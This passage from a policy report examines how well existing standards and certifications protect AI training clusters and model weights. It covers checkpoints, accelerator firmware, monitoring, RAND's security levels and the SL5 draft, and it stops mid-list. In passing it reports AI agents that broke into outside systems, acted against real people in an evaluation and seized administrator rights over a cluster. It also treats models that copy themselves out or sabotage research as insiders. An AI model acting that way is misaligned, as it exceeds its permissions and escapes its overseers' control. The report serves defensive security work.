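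General standards do address firmware. SP 800-53 includes a control on the integrity of software, firmware and information, but it lets each organisation specify which firmware it will check. A company can do this by naming only the firmware of its ordinary servers, which leaves out its accelerators. Even a conscientious company may find accelerator firmware hard to check, because only a few firms make the specialised parts and buyers have little leverage to demand evidence about how they work. IAPS also raises concerns about cables, cooling and power equipment, which an attacker can alter before installation.

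Accelerators also have weaknesses of their own. If a chip's memory is not cleared properly after one customer's job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. Guo and Tomlinson also report research in which attackers disturbed a graphics chip's memory and substantially reduced the accuracy of the model running on it. Leftover data is mainly a problem on shared hardware, so a developer with its own cluster has less reason to worry about it, but the loss of accuracy matters to anyone who needs the model's answers to be right.

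Backups normally improve security, but backups of AI models, called checkpoints, can weaken it. Standards tell organisations to back up important data, keep copies in more than one place and practise restoring them. This is good advice for most records, because the usual fear is losing them. Developers also need many checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run that has lasted for weeks.

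Every checkpoint saved during training is a backup, but it is also a copy of the model that somebody could steal. A developer that saved one every hour during a 90-day run and deleted none would end up with 2,160 copies. Keeping only the latest 24 would leave far fewer to guard and still let the developer recover from a failure within the past day. A standard that treats checkpoints only as backups gives the developer no reason to delete any. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them, and it recommends treating the places that store them as high-privilege systems.

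Companies usually decide how strongly to protect data by classifying it, using categories that come from privacy law, contracts and government rules. These categories were made for things like medical records and defence drawings. A file of weights may contain no personal data or government information, so a company could give it an ordinary classification even though it cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. The foundation therefore wants a standard to name weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets.

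### Monitoring and electromagnetic leakage

A security team normally collects records from every machine, searches them for suspicious activity and disconnects any machine that looks compromised. This is practical when monitoring uses few resources compared with the machines' work, and when one machine can stop without much harm.

Some general security practices fit poorly in a training cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that techniques that work in an office network may be infeasible at a cluster's speeds. Disconnecting a suspicious machine may also interrupt the whole run. For example, if a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $2 per accelerator per hour, each idle hour costs $200,000. An engineer who gets an ambiguous alarm at night therefore has a strong incentive to let the run continue. Frequent hardware faults make the decision harder, since a strange reading usually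 comes from a failing part. Some defective chips even return wrong answers without an error message, so corrupted results are not by themselves a sign of sabotage.

Guo and Tomlinson call for extensive automated logging that doesn't slow down computation, but they don't explain how to achieve both. A developer can get some of the benefit by monitoring places where traffic is light and the stakes are high, such as the management network, the checkpoint store and external connections. This leaves activity between accelerators largely unobserved, and an assessor should expect the developer to disclose that.

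Conventional security tools may miss some of what AI agents do, even when the volume of activity is manageable. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. Participants said that monitoring networks, devices and accounts might not capture unauthorised actions by agents or changes in a model's behaviour. They also noted that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services.

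The remaining gap concerns attackers who never enter the system. Fences, guards and locked doors are enough for most companies, where an intruder has to touch a machine or log in to it. But electronic equipment gives off electromagnetic signals and draws varying amounts of power as it works. A skilled attacker who can measure these, from nearby or through a hidden device, may be able to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Keys are a good target because they are tiny compared with the model weights and can unlock an encrypted copy of them.

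Governments protect some classified sites against this, but the foundation says data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient measures for other sites. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is likely to be poorly defended, but notes that independent researchers have trouble checking because manufacturers keep their designs secret. The evidence for this gap is therefore thinner than for management controllers. The gap also matters to fewer readers, since an attacker needs considerable skill and some way of getting close. Governments worried about foreign spies need to consider it, but an insurer worried about criminals could reasonably ignore it.

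### Passing an assessment with the gaps open

Imagine that a developer seeks ISO/IEC 27001 certification for a training cluster with all of these gaps. Its risk assessment lists stolen passwords, malicious software, fire and loss of data. The auditor finds a firewall at the network edge, promptly updated operating systems, guards at the door and backups that staff have successfully restored. These match the controls the developer chose, and they all work. The auditor even counts the hourly checkpoints in the developer's favour. All of the auditor's findings are correct, and they lead to a recommendation for certification.

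A SOC 2 examination could end the same way. Suppose a company's management states that engineers need a second form of identification, such as a code from a security key, to log in to a server. The auditor samples logins and finds the second form in every case. The servers' management controllers still share one old password, but they are not part of the login that management described. The auditor's opinion on that control is accurate, but a thief who knows the old password can bypass the control through the controllers.

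Auditors can't fairly be blamed for most of this. An auditor who failed a developer for breaking an unpublished rule would be replacing the standard with a personal opinion. The result would then depend on which auditor the developer hired, and customers could not compare certificates. Newman's *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development* describes standards as the means of turning broad policy aims into measurable technical requirements. Until someone has written those requirements for AI clusters, auditors have nothing definite to measure.

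Auditors keep some responsibility. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor can challenge a risk assessment that leaves out weight theft, and a SOC 2 auditor can question whether management's chosen controls are suitable. But an auditor who has never worked with accelerators may not think to ask about their firmware, and one who does ask has no accepted reference for judging whether the developer's answer is adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the same problem for developers, who can either treat a cluster as an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, with no consistent basis for assessing them.

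### Standards written for AI data centres

In June 2026 ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 033, a specification for the platforms that host AI applications in data centres and at smaller sites, so it is no longer strictly true that no AI-specific standard exists. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the specification prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have unlimited rights over a machine, and includes support for checking that system components are unaltered when a machine starts.

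Several of its provisions address the gaps directly, including isolation between customers who share an accelerator, recovery of training after an attack, and logs that an intruder cannot alter or delete. One service ties decryption to particular hardware, so a thief who copied an encrypted checkpoint could not read it on another machine. Another keeps a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained, which would help investigators look into suspected tampering.

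Taken literally, IAPS's statement that no standard exists is therefore out of date, but there may still be no agreed standard. Guo and Tomlinson, writing for NIST a month after ETSI published, still found "a lack of established standards, guidelines, and best practices" for the security of AI data centres. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists TS 104 033 among its public certificates and audit reports. The specification concerns the computing platform, and the groups of requirements that Help Net Security lists do not include staff vetting, guards or electromagnetic leakage, so an assessor would need other sources for those. Help Net Security's summary also uses "should" for many of the AI-specific provisions. In a standard, that word normally marks a recommendation, so a certifier would have to check the specification's exact wording before treating those provisions as conditions.

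The American effort is at an earlier stage. NIST described its workshop of 22 and 23 July 2026 as part of its work to develop standards for secure AI data centres. According to the agenda, Tomlinson, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave a talk titled "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" in the same session as a talk on an overlay called Security Level 5. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson followed on 27 July, with comments open until 25 September.

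By early December 2026, NIST appeared to have released no revised or final version of Guo and Tomlinson's draft and no collection of the comments on it. The text of the wider framework does not seem to have been published either, so outsiders know its title but not what it would require. CAISI has meanwhile been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for the framework needs to know about this change, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

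In October, NIST joined two other agencies in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' rules during training or testing. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its incident-response guidance and may revise its logging guidance. Better logging guidance could eventually narrow the monitoring gap, but none of these documents specifies what a secure training cluster must have.

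The earlier work on supercomputers suggests how long controls for AI data centres could take. NIST published the supercomputer threat analysis in 2024 and the first draft of its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025) the following May, then extended the comment period into August. The AI analysis is still a draft, so at a similar pace, even a first draft of the controls would be unlikely before mid-2027.

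Such controls could become binding soon after they are issued. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that NIST's draft is voluntary for private companies. But the firm expects that a final version could enter federal purchasing rules and contracts, as SP 800-53 did through FedRAMP. It also says the draft's security measures focus more on data centre operators than on model owners. If NIST keeps that emphasis, most of the new requirements could apply to the operator of a rented cluster rather than to the developer renting it.

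## What a common minimum could require

The gaps in the general standards would matter less if a separate list set out what every AI developer must do. Several organisations have published such lists or begun work on them. Whether a certifier could use one as a common minimum depends largely on its wording, since a certifier can enforce a requirement only if a company can fail it.

### When a requirement is a minimum

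A minimum requirement applies to every company in a defined class, and an assessor can check whether each company meets it. A company that doesn't meet it fails the assessment. Much of the published advice on AI security lacks at least one of these properties.

How strict a common minimum can be depends on whom it covers. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) defines a developer as any business, organisation or individual that creates or adapts an AI model. This includes both a shop that adapts a free model to answer customers' emails and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Any requirement that the shop can reasonably meet will be undemanding for the company. Requirements could be stricter for a narrower class, such as companies that hold unreleased models above some level of capability, but someone would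 then have to measure capability and decide which companies belong.

The class should also include unreleased models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that theft, misuse by insiders and harmful actions by autonomous systems can all happen before release.

A requirement is checkable if two competent assessors with the same evidence would normally reach the same verdict. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, advises companies to set up bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for reporting flaws) "when appropriate". This may be good advice, but it isn't checkable, because a company without a programme can always say that one is not yet appropriate.

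A company cannot make up for failing a minimum requirement by doing well elsewhere. Under a points system, excellent guards could offset a checkpoint store that every employee can read. An all-or-nothing rule prevents this, but it works badly with a long list because assessors make mistakes. Suppose an assessor has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a company on each requirement the company meets, and the errors are independent. A fully compliant company would pass a list of ten requirements about 90% of the time, but a list of 110, the number in CMMC Level 2, only about 33% of the time. A common minimum should therefore be short, or give companies a way to contest findings and repair faults.

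### Measures and outcomes

A requirement can prescribe a measure or state an outcome, and ETSI's standard does both. One measure it prescribes is that developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they make available to others. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single weight produces a different one. An assessor can recalculate the hash in minutes and compare it with the published one, and a second assessor would get the same answer. But a match shows only that the file is the one the developer released, not whether anyone could have stolen it.

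Another provision specifies an outcome: AI systems must be able to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This is closer to what a reader of the certificate cares about, and it leaves developers free to choose their own defences. But the assessor has to decide which attacks to try. If 20 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that figure assumes the 20 attempts are a random sample of what real attackers would do, whereas a good attacker looks for the method most likely to work.

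An outcome is easier to check when the requirement sets limits on the attack. For example, it could require that five testers, starting with an ordinary researcher's account, be unable to copy a checkpoint within ten working days. Assessors might still disagree about how skilled the testers need to be, but they would agree on the target, the starting point and the time. Such a test costs much more than reading a configuration file, so a minimum can include only a few.

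It seems best to prescribe a specific measure where one is known to work on nearly every system, such as giving each person a separate account. Requiring an outcome instead suits areas where systems differ or good methods are still developing, such as monitoring the traffic between accelerators.

### ETSI EN 304 223 and the British code

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the ETSI standard builds on this code and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies. ETSI first issued a specification, TS 104 223, which Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes as 13 principles divided into 72 trackable items. The full European Standard, which ETSI adopted on 8 December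 2025, also has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. That gives it a higher formal status than the other candidates, but companies do not have to follow it unless a law or contract refers to it. The catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

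About a third of the provisions in ETSI's standard use only "should", which makes them recommendations. The difference between requirements and recommendations matters most in monitoring. Organisations that run AI systems must log what the system and its users do, but analysing those logs is only recommended, so a company could meet the requirement without ever reading them. The standard also recommends, but does not require, the use of independent security testers.

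Some of the mandatory provisions are vague where AI developers most need them to be exact. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place for model weights that could be confidential. They must also evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures", which, read literally, does not require them to carry those measures out. Another provision requires them to have tools that secure their assets, so they must do something. However, a developer could defend doing very little, because the provisions contain no figure or named measure that an assessor who disagreed could cite.

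Other provisions are firmer. Developers must keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the connections between them. They must also create dedicated development environments, using technical controls to separate these environments from other systems and limit each user's rights. An assessor could therefore use the standard to examine the research systems that product certificates tend to omit. ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, would have to define what "proportionate" means in practice. The standard has no provisions on guards, staff vetting, accelerator firmware or management networks.

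### NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and AISI

NIST's control overlays would probably suit an assessor best if they were finished. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified" sets of controls. If NIST keeps to that definition, the overlays would fill in the blanks that SP 800-53 leaves to each organisation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for developers. An AI development environment needs the last of these.

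NIST published a concept paper for the project, then called COSAiS, in August 2025. It followed in January 2026 with an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast whether a borrower will repay (NIST, 2026). On 20 October, NIST renamed the project COSIS under the same executive order that changed CAISI's name, but the project's page listed no newer draft. The overlay for developers was still only planned, fourteen months after the concept paper.

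The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its finished *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* on 22 June 2026. The document explains how companies that train and distribute models should carry out the controls in the association's AI Controls Matrix, which has 18 domains, from audit to the management of staff devices. Each entry pairs a short control specification with longer guidelines. An assessor could fail a company for not meeting the specification, but the guidelines are recommendations.

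The audit domain shows how far such specifications can be checked. One requires an independent assessment "according to relevant standards at least annually". The assessor can easily confirm that an assessment took place within the year, but the company has a say in which standards were relevant, so the control would be much stronger if an agreed standard for AI environments already existed. Another requires companies to establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain a plan for correcting audit findings. Signed documents would satisfy most of these requirements, so a good assessor would concentrate on "apply" and ask to see faults that the company had fixed.

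Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. The proposal sets out the practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent for frontier developers. AISI argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that those risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the proposal as technical guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

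AISI's focus therefore fits AI development environments better than a standard for AI systems in general does. But AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so no company can fail the proposal in its present form. AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but had listed no follow-up to the proposal by 25 November. Any minimum for test environments should also cover AISI, since agents in one of its cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

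The ten American practices of October 2026 for incidents involving AI agents are also voluntary, but some would be easy to turn into requirements. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they include strict network allowlists, which list the only addresses a system may contact, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. An assessor can test this by trying to reach an unlisted address from inside the sandbox. In the Anthropic and Irregular case, that test would probably have revealed the internet connection that Anthropic believed was closed.

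| Candidate | Status in late 2026 | Intended user | Content | Can an assessor fail a company on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British code | Voluntary; the basis for ETSI's standard | Organisations that build or run AI | Principles for secure AI | Not as a voluntary code |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted European Standard; voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it | Anyone who builds, adapts or runs AI, and those who control its data | 13 principles from design to disposal | Yes on inventory and hashes; hardly on protection of weights |
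| NIST's overlays | Concept paper and one outline | Users and developers of AI | Controls selected from SP 800-53 | Not yet |
| AI Controls Matrix | Version 1.1 guidelines published | Model providers, among others | 18 domains of controls | Yes, though some controls mainly concern policies |
| AISI's proposal | Published as a contribution to best practice | Frontier AI developers | Urgent technical practices and controls | No |

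### One requirement, from sentence to test

A usable minimum could adopt ETSI's inventory and specify what the standard leaves open about weights. An assessor would have to decide what several terms mean before testing a requirement such as "every copy of the weights is inventoried and access is limited to named identities".

"Every copy" has to mean every copy held by the developer or by someone else on its behalf, such as a cloud host or an evaluator, including checkpoints, backups and compressed versions. It cannot sensibly include copies that have already been stolen. For weights loaded into the memory of working servers, the inventory can list the servers. Each entry should give the copy's location, its hash, the person responsible, when it was made and when it should be deleted.

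"Access" should include the ability to read the file, use the key that decrypts it, or grant oneself either right. A "named identity" is one person, or one agent or program for which a named person is responsible. Without these definitions, a developer could list twenty people with permission to read the file and leave out the administrators who can change those permissions.

NIST's guide to assessing the controls in SP 800-53 divides assessment methods into examining, interviewing and testing. Here the assessor would start by examining the inventory and comparing it with records that the inventory's keepers do not control, such as the storage system's totals. If the inventory lists 24 copies of two terabytes each, they should take up 48 terabytes. If 70 terabytes are in use, the developer has to explain the other 22, which is enough space for eleven more copies. The assessor would also expand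 every group on the access list into individual people and compare them with the personnel department's list of people who have left.

The interviews should include people who did not write the procedure. A storage administrator can explain how deletion works, but a researcher who tests checkpoints is more likely to know where people put copies when they are in a hurry. The assessor might ask an engineer on night duty how they would access the weights if the approval system failed, since emergency accounts often bypass the normal rules. The cloud host should confirm which of its staff could access the storage.

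The assessor has to check the inventory against the storage in both directions. Picking entries from the inventory and finding the files shows that the listed copies exist. Unlisted copies can be found only by starting from the storage and looking for each file in the inventory. If 100 of 10,000 large files are unlisted copies, a random sample of 60 files has about a 55% chance of missing all of them. A program that compares every large file with the inventory would do much better, though it could still miss copies on systems it cannot search. The assessor should therefore also ask a researcher to save a new checkpoint, then see whether it appears in the inventory within the promised time.

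To test access, the assessor would try to read a checkpoint with an ordinary employee's account, a former employee's account and an agent's credential. They would then try again through the backup system and the management network, where the usual permissions may not apply.

The rules for failure should be written down before the assessment begins. An unlisted copy older than the permitted delay would be a failure, because the requirement covers every copy. A successful attempt to read the weights from an unlisted account would also be a failure, as would a shared password that lets several people log in under one name. A wrong date in an otherwise accurate entry could be a minor fault that the developer corrects immediately. If the cloud host refuses to answer, the assessor cannot conclude that the developer meets the requirement, and the developer should not pass until someone supplies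 the evidence.

The sentence restricts access to named identities but does not limit their number, so a developer could pass all these tests with 3,000 names on the access list. A better version would require each person's access to have a recorded reason and an expiry date. A named engineer could still copy the weights and leave with them, so the minimum would also need a separate requirement, such as approval by two people.

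### The case for a single minimum

Customers could compare developers if all of them had to meet the same requirements. Today, one developer's certificate may be based on controls that another developer never considered. The comparison would still be rough, because passing would not show whether a company barely met the minimum or far exceeded it. But buyers would know that no certified company keeps unlisted checkpoints, which they cannot learn from current certificates.

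A minimum would also limit how far companies can compete by cutting security. Strict controls slow researchers down, so a developer that adopts them alone may release its models later than its rivals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that AI companies and governments must avoid a race to the bottom, starting with models that companies use only internally, since these are likely to be the most capable and dangerous. A minimum works only where someone can enforce it. A developer in another country might ignore it and avoid the delays that careful companies accept. This is a good reason to seek international agreement, but a national rule would still stop domestic companies from undercutting each other on security.

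Lawmakers and courts also need common terms. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that without shared standards, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them, and courts are less certain who is liable. It proposes hazard levels for AI, each with its own safeguards, modelled on American rules for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. But a law that relies on a standard can only be as exact as that standard. If a statute required conformity with ETSI's standard, for example, courts would have to decide what the standard means by "proportionate protections", perhaps after a theft.

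### The case against it

Companies tend to treat a minimum as a target. Their security budgets are limited, so if the assessor checks the inventory but ignores the management network, managers have a reason to spend on the inventory rather than the network. The best protection is to choose requirements that are hard to meet without real security. A company can easily write a policy document for an audit, but paperwork is much less help in passing a full search of its storage for unlisted copies. Assessors can also run some tests without notice.

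Minimum requirements also go out of date. ETSI adopted its standard in December 2025, and before the deadline for national adoption, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The standard limits the permissions an AI system may have on other systems, which is relevant to those incidents, but its examples of AI-specific threats are attacks on models, such as data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data). A standards body can reduce this problem by keeping the requirement stable and putting fast-changing details, such as the list of tests, in an annex that it revises every few months. Developers would then have less time to prepare for each change, and the body would need permanent staff to revise the annex.

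An assessment would burden small companies more, because much of its cost does not depend on a company's size. A hypothetical $300,000 assessment would take 3% of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $10 million, and 0.003% for one that earns $10 billion. The same concern led the Department of War to suspend part of CMMC. A carefully defined class of covered companies would leave out most small ones, since a firm that adapts a freely available model has no secret weights to lose. But a company of 30 people that holds the weights of a highly capable model should not be exempt, since a thief gains as much from its copy as from a large company's. A government that wants such companies to survive could subsidise the assessment.

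The objection that minimum requirements lock in weak practice is harder to answer. The companies that must meet a minimum often help to write it and have an interest in requiring only what most of them already do. Once a company has passed, it may cite that as a reason to refuse its security manager more money. Publishing a date on which each requirement will become stricter helps with planned improvements, but not with defences that have yet to be invented.

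This objection matters most to a government that fears foreign intelligence services. A short list of requirements that every developer can meet soon will mostly stop careless mistakes and ordinary criminals. Britain's Cyber Essentials, which requires five basic technical controls, has a similarly modest aim. A common minimum for AI would be worthwhile with that aim, as long as nobody presents a pass as proof that the weights are safe from spies. Developers that spies are likely to target need stronger requirements, such as those in RAND's security levels, which depend on the kind of attacker each level is meant to stop.

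## Requirements that rise with the attacker

Most discussion of how much protection different attackers call for uses the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each matches a stronger class of attacker. RAND did not write them for certification, and describes the lists of measures behind them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", though a minister or an insurer could now plausibly ask a developer for "an SL3 certificate".

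### How RAND built the levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies. They used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at model weights. These range from guessing a password or finding a badly protected extra copy to bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's equipment and reading a machine's electromagnetic signals. Attackers have used the great majority of the 38 against real systems. The researchers also included a few with no public case, because either several experts vouched for secret cases or most thought the method likely to emerge.

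They had divided attacks into five classes by the attacker's resources, and defined each level as the protection needed to stop one class.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional efforts | Professional individuals; capable groups pursuing low-priority targets |
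| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A leading state can mount more than a hundred standard operations a year but gives top priority to very few. So whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 against that state depends on how badly the state wants the model, and neither the developer nor an assessor can observe that.

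RAND asked the experts to rate how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and used the ratings to assign measures to levels. A measure against a vector generally went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for the stronger ones, so the SL3 list does not need defences against them. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, because measures affect one another and a good system needs several layers. It calls each finished list a benchmark, meaning an estimate of the minimum that a system at that level would have.

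The benchmarks cover only the theft or copying of weights, not tampering with a model. A later RAND report applies five matching levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are much harder to contain than weights because they are in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A certificate that states a security level would therefore also have to name the asset the level applies to.

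### From SL3 to SL5

Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. SL2 consists mostly of good ordinary practice. Its threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, but the SL3 threat model includes them.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with a limit in hardware on how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network |
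| Premises | Guards or locks at all times; routine sweeps for unauthorised devices | No devices near the equipment; meticulous logs of all access | Supervision of everyone who enters |
| Suppliers | Security in proportion to the developer's own | Audits of the source code in hardware that staff use | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Existing standards | SP 800-171, and later CMMC Level 3 | FedRAMP High | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |
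| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |

At SL3, a researcher who wants to examine a model's weights works through a narrow software interface that makes copying them difficult, and policy can require several people to approve what she does. At SL5, she works under supervision on machines with no outside connection, and data transfer rules would stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. RAND exempts models in production from full isolation and says that serving customers at SL5 will need more research.

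RAND's benchmarks can include a whole certification scheme as a single item. SP 800-171, the basis of CMMC Level 2, is one entry at SL3, and FedRAMP High is one entry at SL4. A developer that met both could still lack most of the measures RAND adds to them, such as the limit on how fast data can leave.

Certification would probably have to start at SL3, the lowest level that covers insiders. NIST's agenda for the July 2026 workshop lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre titled "RAND SL3 Standard", so RAND appears to have a standard for that level. The agenda gives no summary, and the standard does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it turns the benchmark's vaguer entries, such as "security-minded hardware sourcing", into requirements that a company could fail.

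### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The top level, SL5, does have a public draft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out as version 0.1 in March, and the SL5 Task Force updated it in June. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53 with 43 controls in ten families. The task force is a non-profit effort that brings together security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to.

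The SL5 task force's 43 controls cover only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. A developer that met all 43 would still not meet SL5, which would also require most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The task force has left the detailed mapping of those baseline controls to later revisions.

The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. Its requirements cover more than RAND's benchmarks do. They are meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft, and to protect research code, training data and model outputs as well as the weights. The main case considered is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose model may be worth more used inside the company than sold.

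**Network.** The developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within it, "weight enclaves" contain the systems that use the weights directly, and each enclave stays in one facility. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who evades every other control still cannot take the weights in a useful time. For a two-terabyte model, a limit of about half a megabit per second would make the theft take a year, or three months if the thief compressed the weights to a quarter of their size. The same limit would allow roughly 10,000 English words a second, but it is far too low for accelerators at two sites to train a model together in the usual way. The March text gives no figure for the limit and lets developers decide how often to test whether data can get out, so an assessor would have to judge the developer's choices.

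**Physical.** Thiergart and colleagues adapt ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. All equipment on the protected network is kept in "red zones" with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, interlocking double doors and no wireless devices. Racks in the enclaves have shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility. Self-accreditation may be a reasonable way to start a voluntary programme, but a certificate would require accreditation by someone outside the company.

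**Machine.** Accelerators would have to protect the weights even from their host computers. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator could decrypt it. The chips would also encrypt the traffic between them, prove their identity and configuration, and resist tampering. Current commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell depends on a separate processor for part of this isolation, and chip makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Current designs also cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Manufacturers have to build these protections in at the design stage, so developers would have to request them years before the chips arrive.

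**Personnel.** The developer would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. Only people cleared for the highest level may enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The developer would screen staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It would not have a government's powers to do this, which the proposal acknowledges limits what vetting can find. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) explained that developers do not simply adopt government clearances because they take too long for the industry and a large share of its technical staff are not American citizens.

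**Supply chain.** This part covers training data as well as chips and other hardware, because data can also carry an attack. Developers would hold all outside data in a separate staging area and screen it for content designed to corrupt a model. The authors concede that even the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so they also require developers to invest in detection research. An assessor who confirmed that the staging area, screening software and research programme all exist could correctly find that the developer conforms, even if poisoned data still gets through.

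Screening is one of the three main questions that the task force leaves open. It also doubts whether private vetting can ever be enough without government help, and whether a long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. If no such link is safe, large amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted disks, which could rule out training across distant sites. The draft counts AI models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research as a kind of insider, but it doesn't yet contain measures aimed specifically at them. After the incidents of 2026, a certifier would want those measures before relying on the draft.

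### Tying security to what a model can do

So far, developers have mostly used their own safety policies to decide which models need which security level. A developer typically names a capability that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as serious help with making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. Once a model reaches the capability threshold, the policy requires a stated degree of protection.

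*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy for an imaginary developer, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The policy sets RAND's SL3 goals as the minimum, requires more as the risk rises, and calls for independent verification of high-stakes decisions. Google DeepMind's first framework similarly equated its first level above ordinary industry practice with roughly SL3. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed attackers that its security standard did not aim to stop, including about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A certificate would be more useful with such a list, because readers could see which attackers it does not cover.

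These policies depend on timing, because a test can reveal a dangerous capability only in a model or checkpoint that already exists. If strong protection begins after the test, a thief who is already inside can take the weights first. A careful developer therefore has to predict what a model will be able to do and protect the training run from its first day. For SL5, the developer has to predict years ahead, because the buildings and chips take years to prepare. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force expects that, on the present path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

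The developer also sets the thresholds and runs most of the tests. Under the SL5 draft, too, the organisation designates the models that need protection. A low estimate of a model's abilities saves the developer a great deal of money, so an outsider has to check that estimate as well as the controls.

It is hard to establish which level any developer meets today. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, and that a few were well behind. She said this was her own impression and that no public source stated it. Her estimate and other claims from 2025 that developers had yet to reach SL3 are too old to describe developers in late 2026.

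In OpenAI's more recent July incident, agents gained full administrator rights over a research cluster, but the weights may have had separate protection, so the incident does not settle the matter either. Since RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for two independent layers, an assessor should ask what the second layer was and whether the agents breached it.

### From controls to a level

An assessor who writes "SL3" on a certificate makes a claim about what would happen if a criminal syndicate or an insider tried to steal the weights. The assessor has seen only the developer's controls. To get from the controls to the claim, the assessor needs four things to be true:

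1. The environment has every measure in the SL3 benchmark.
2. Each measure works as intended in that environment.
3. Together, the measures leave no route that this class of attacker could use.
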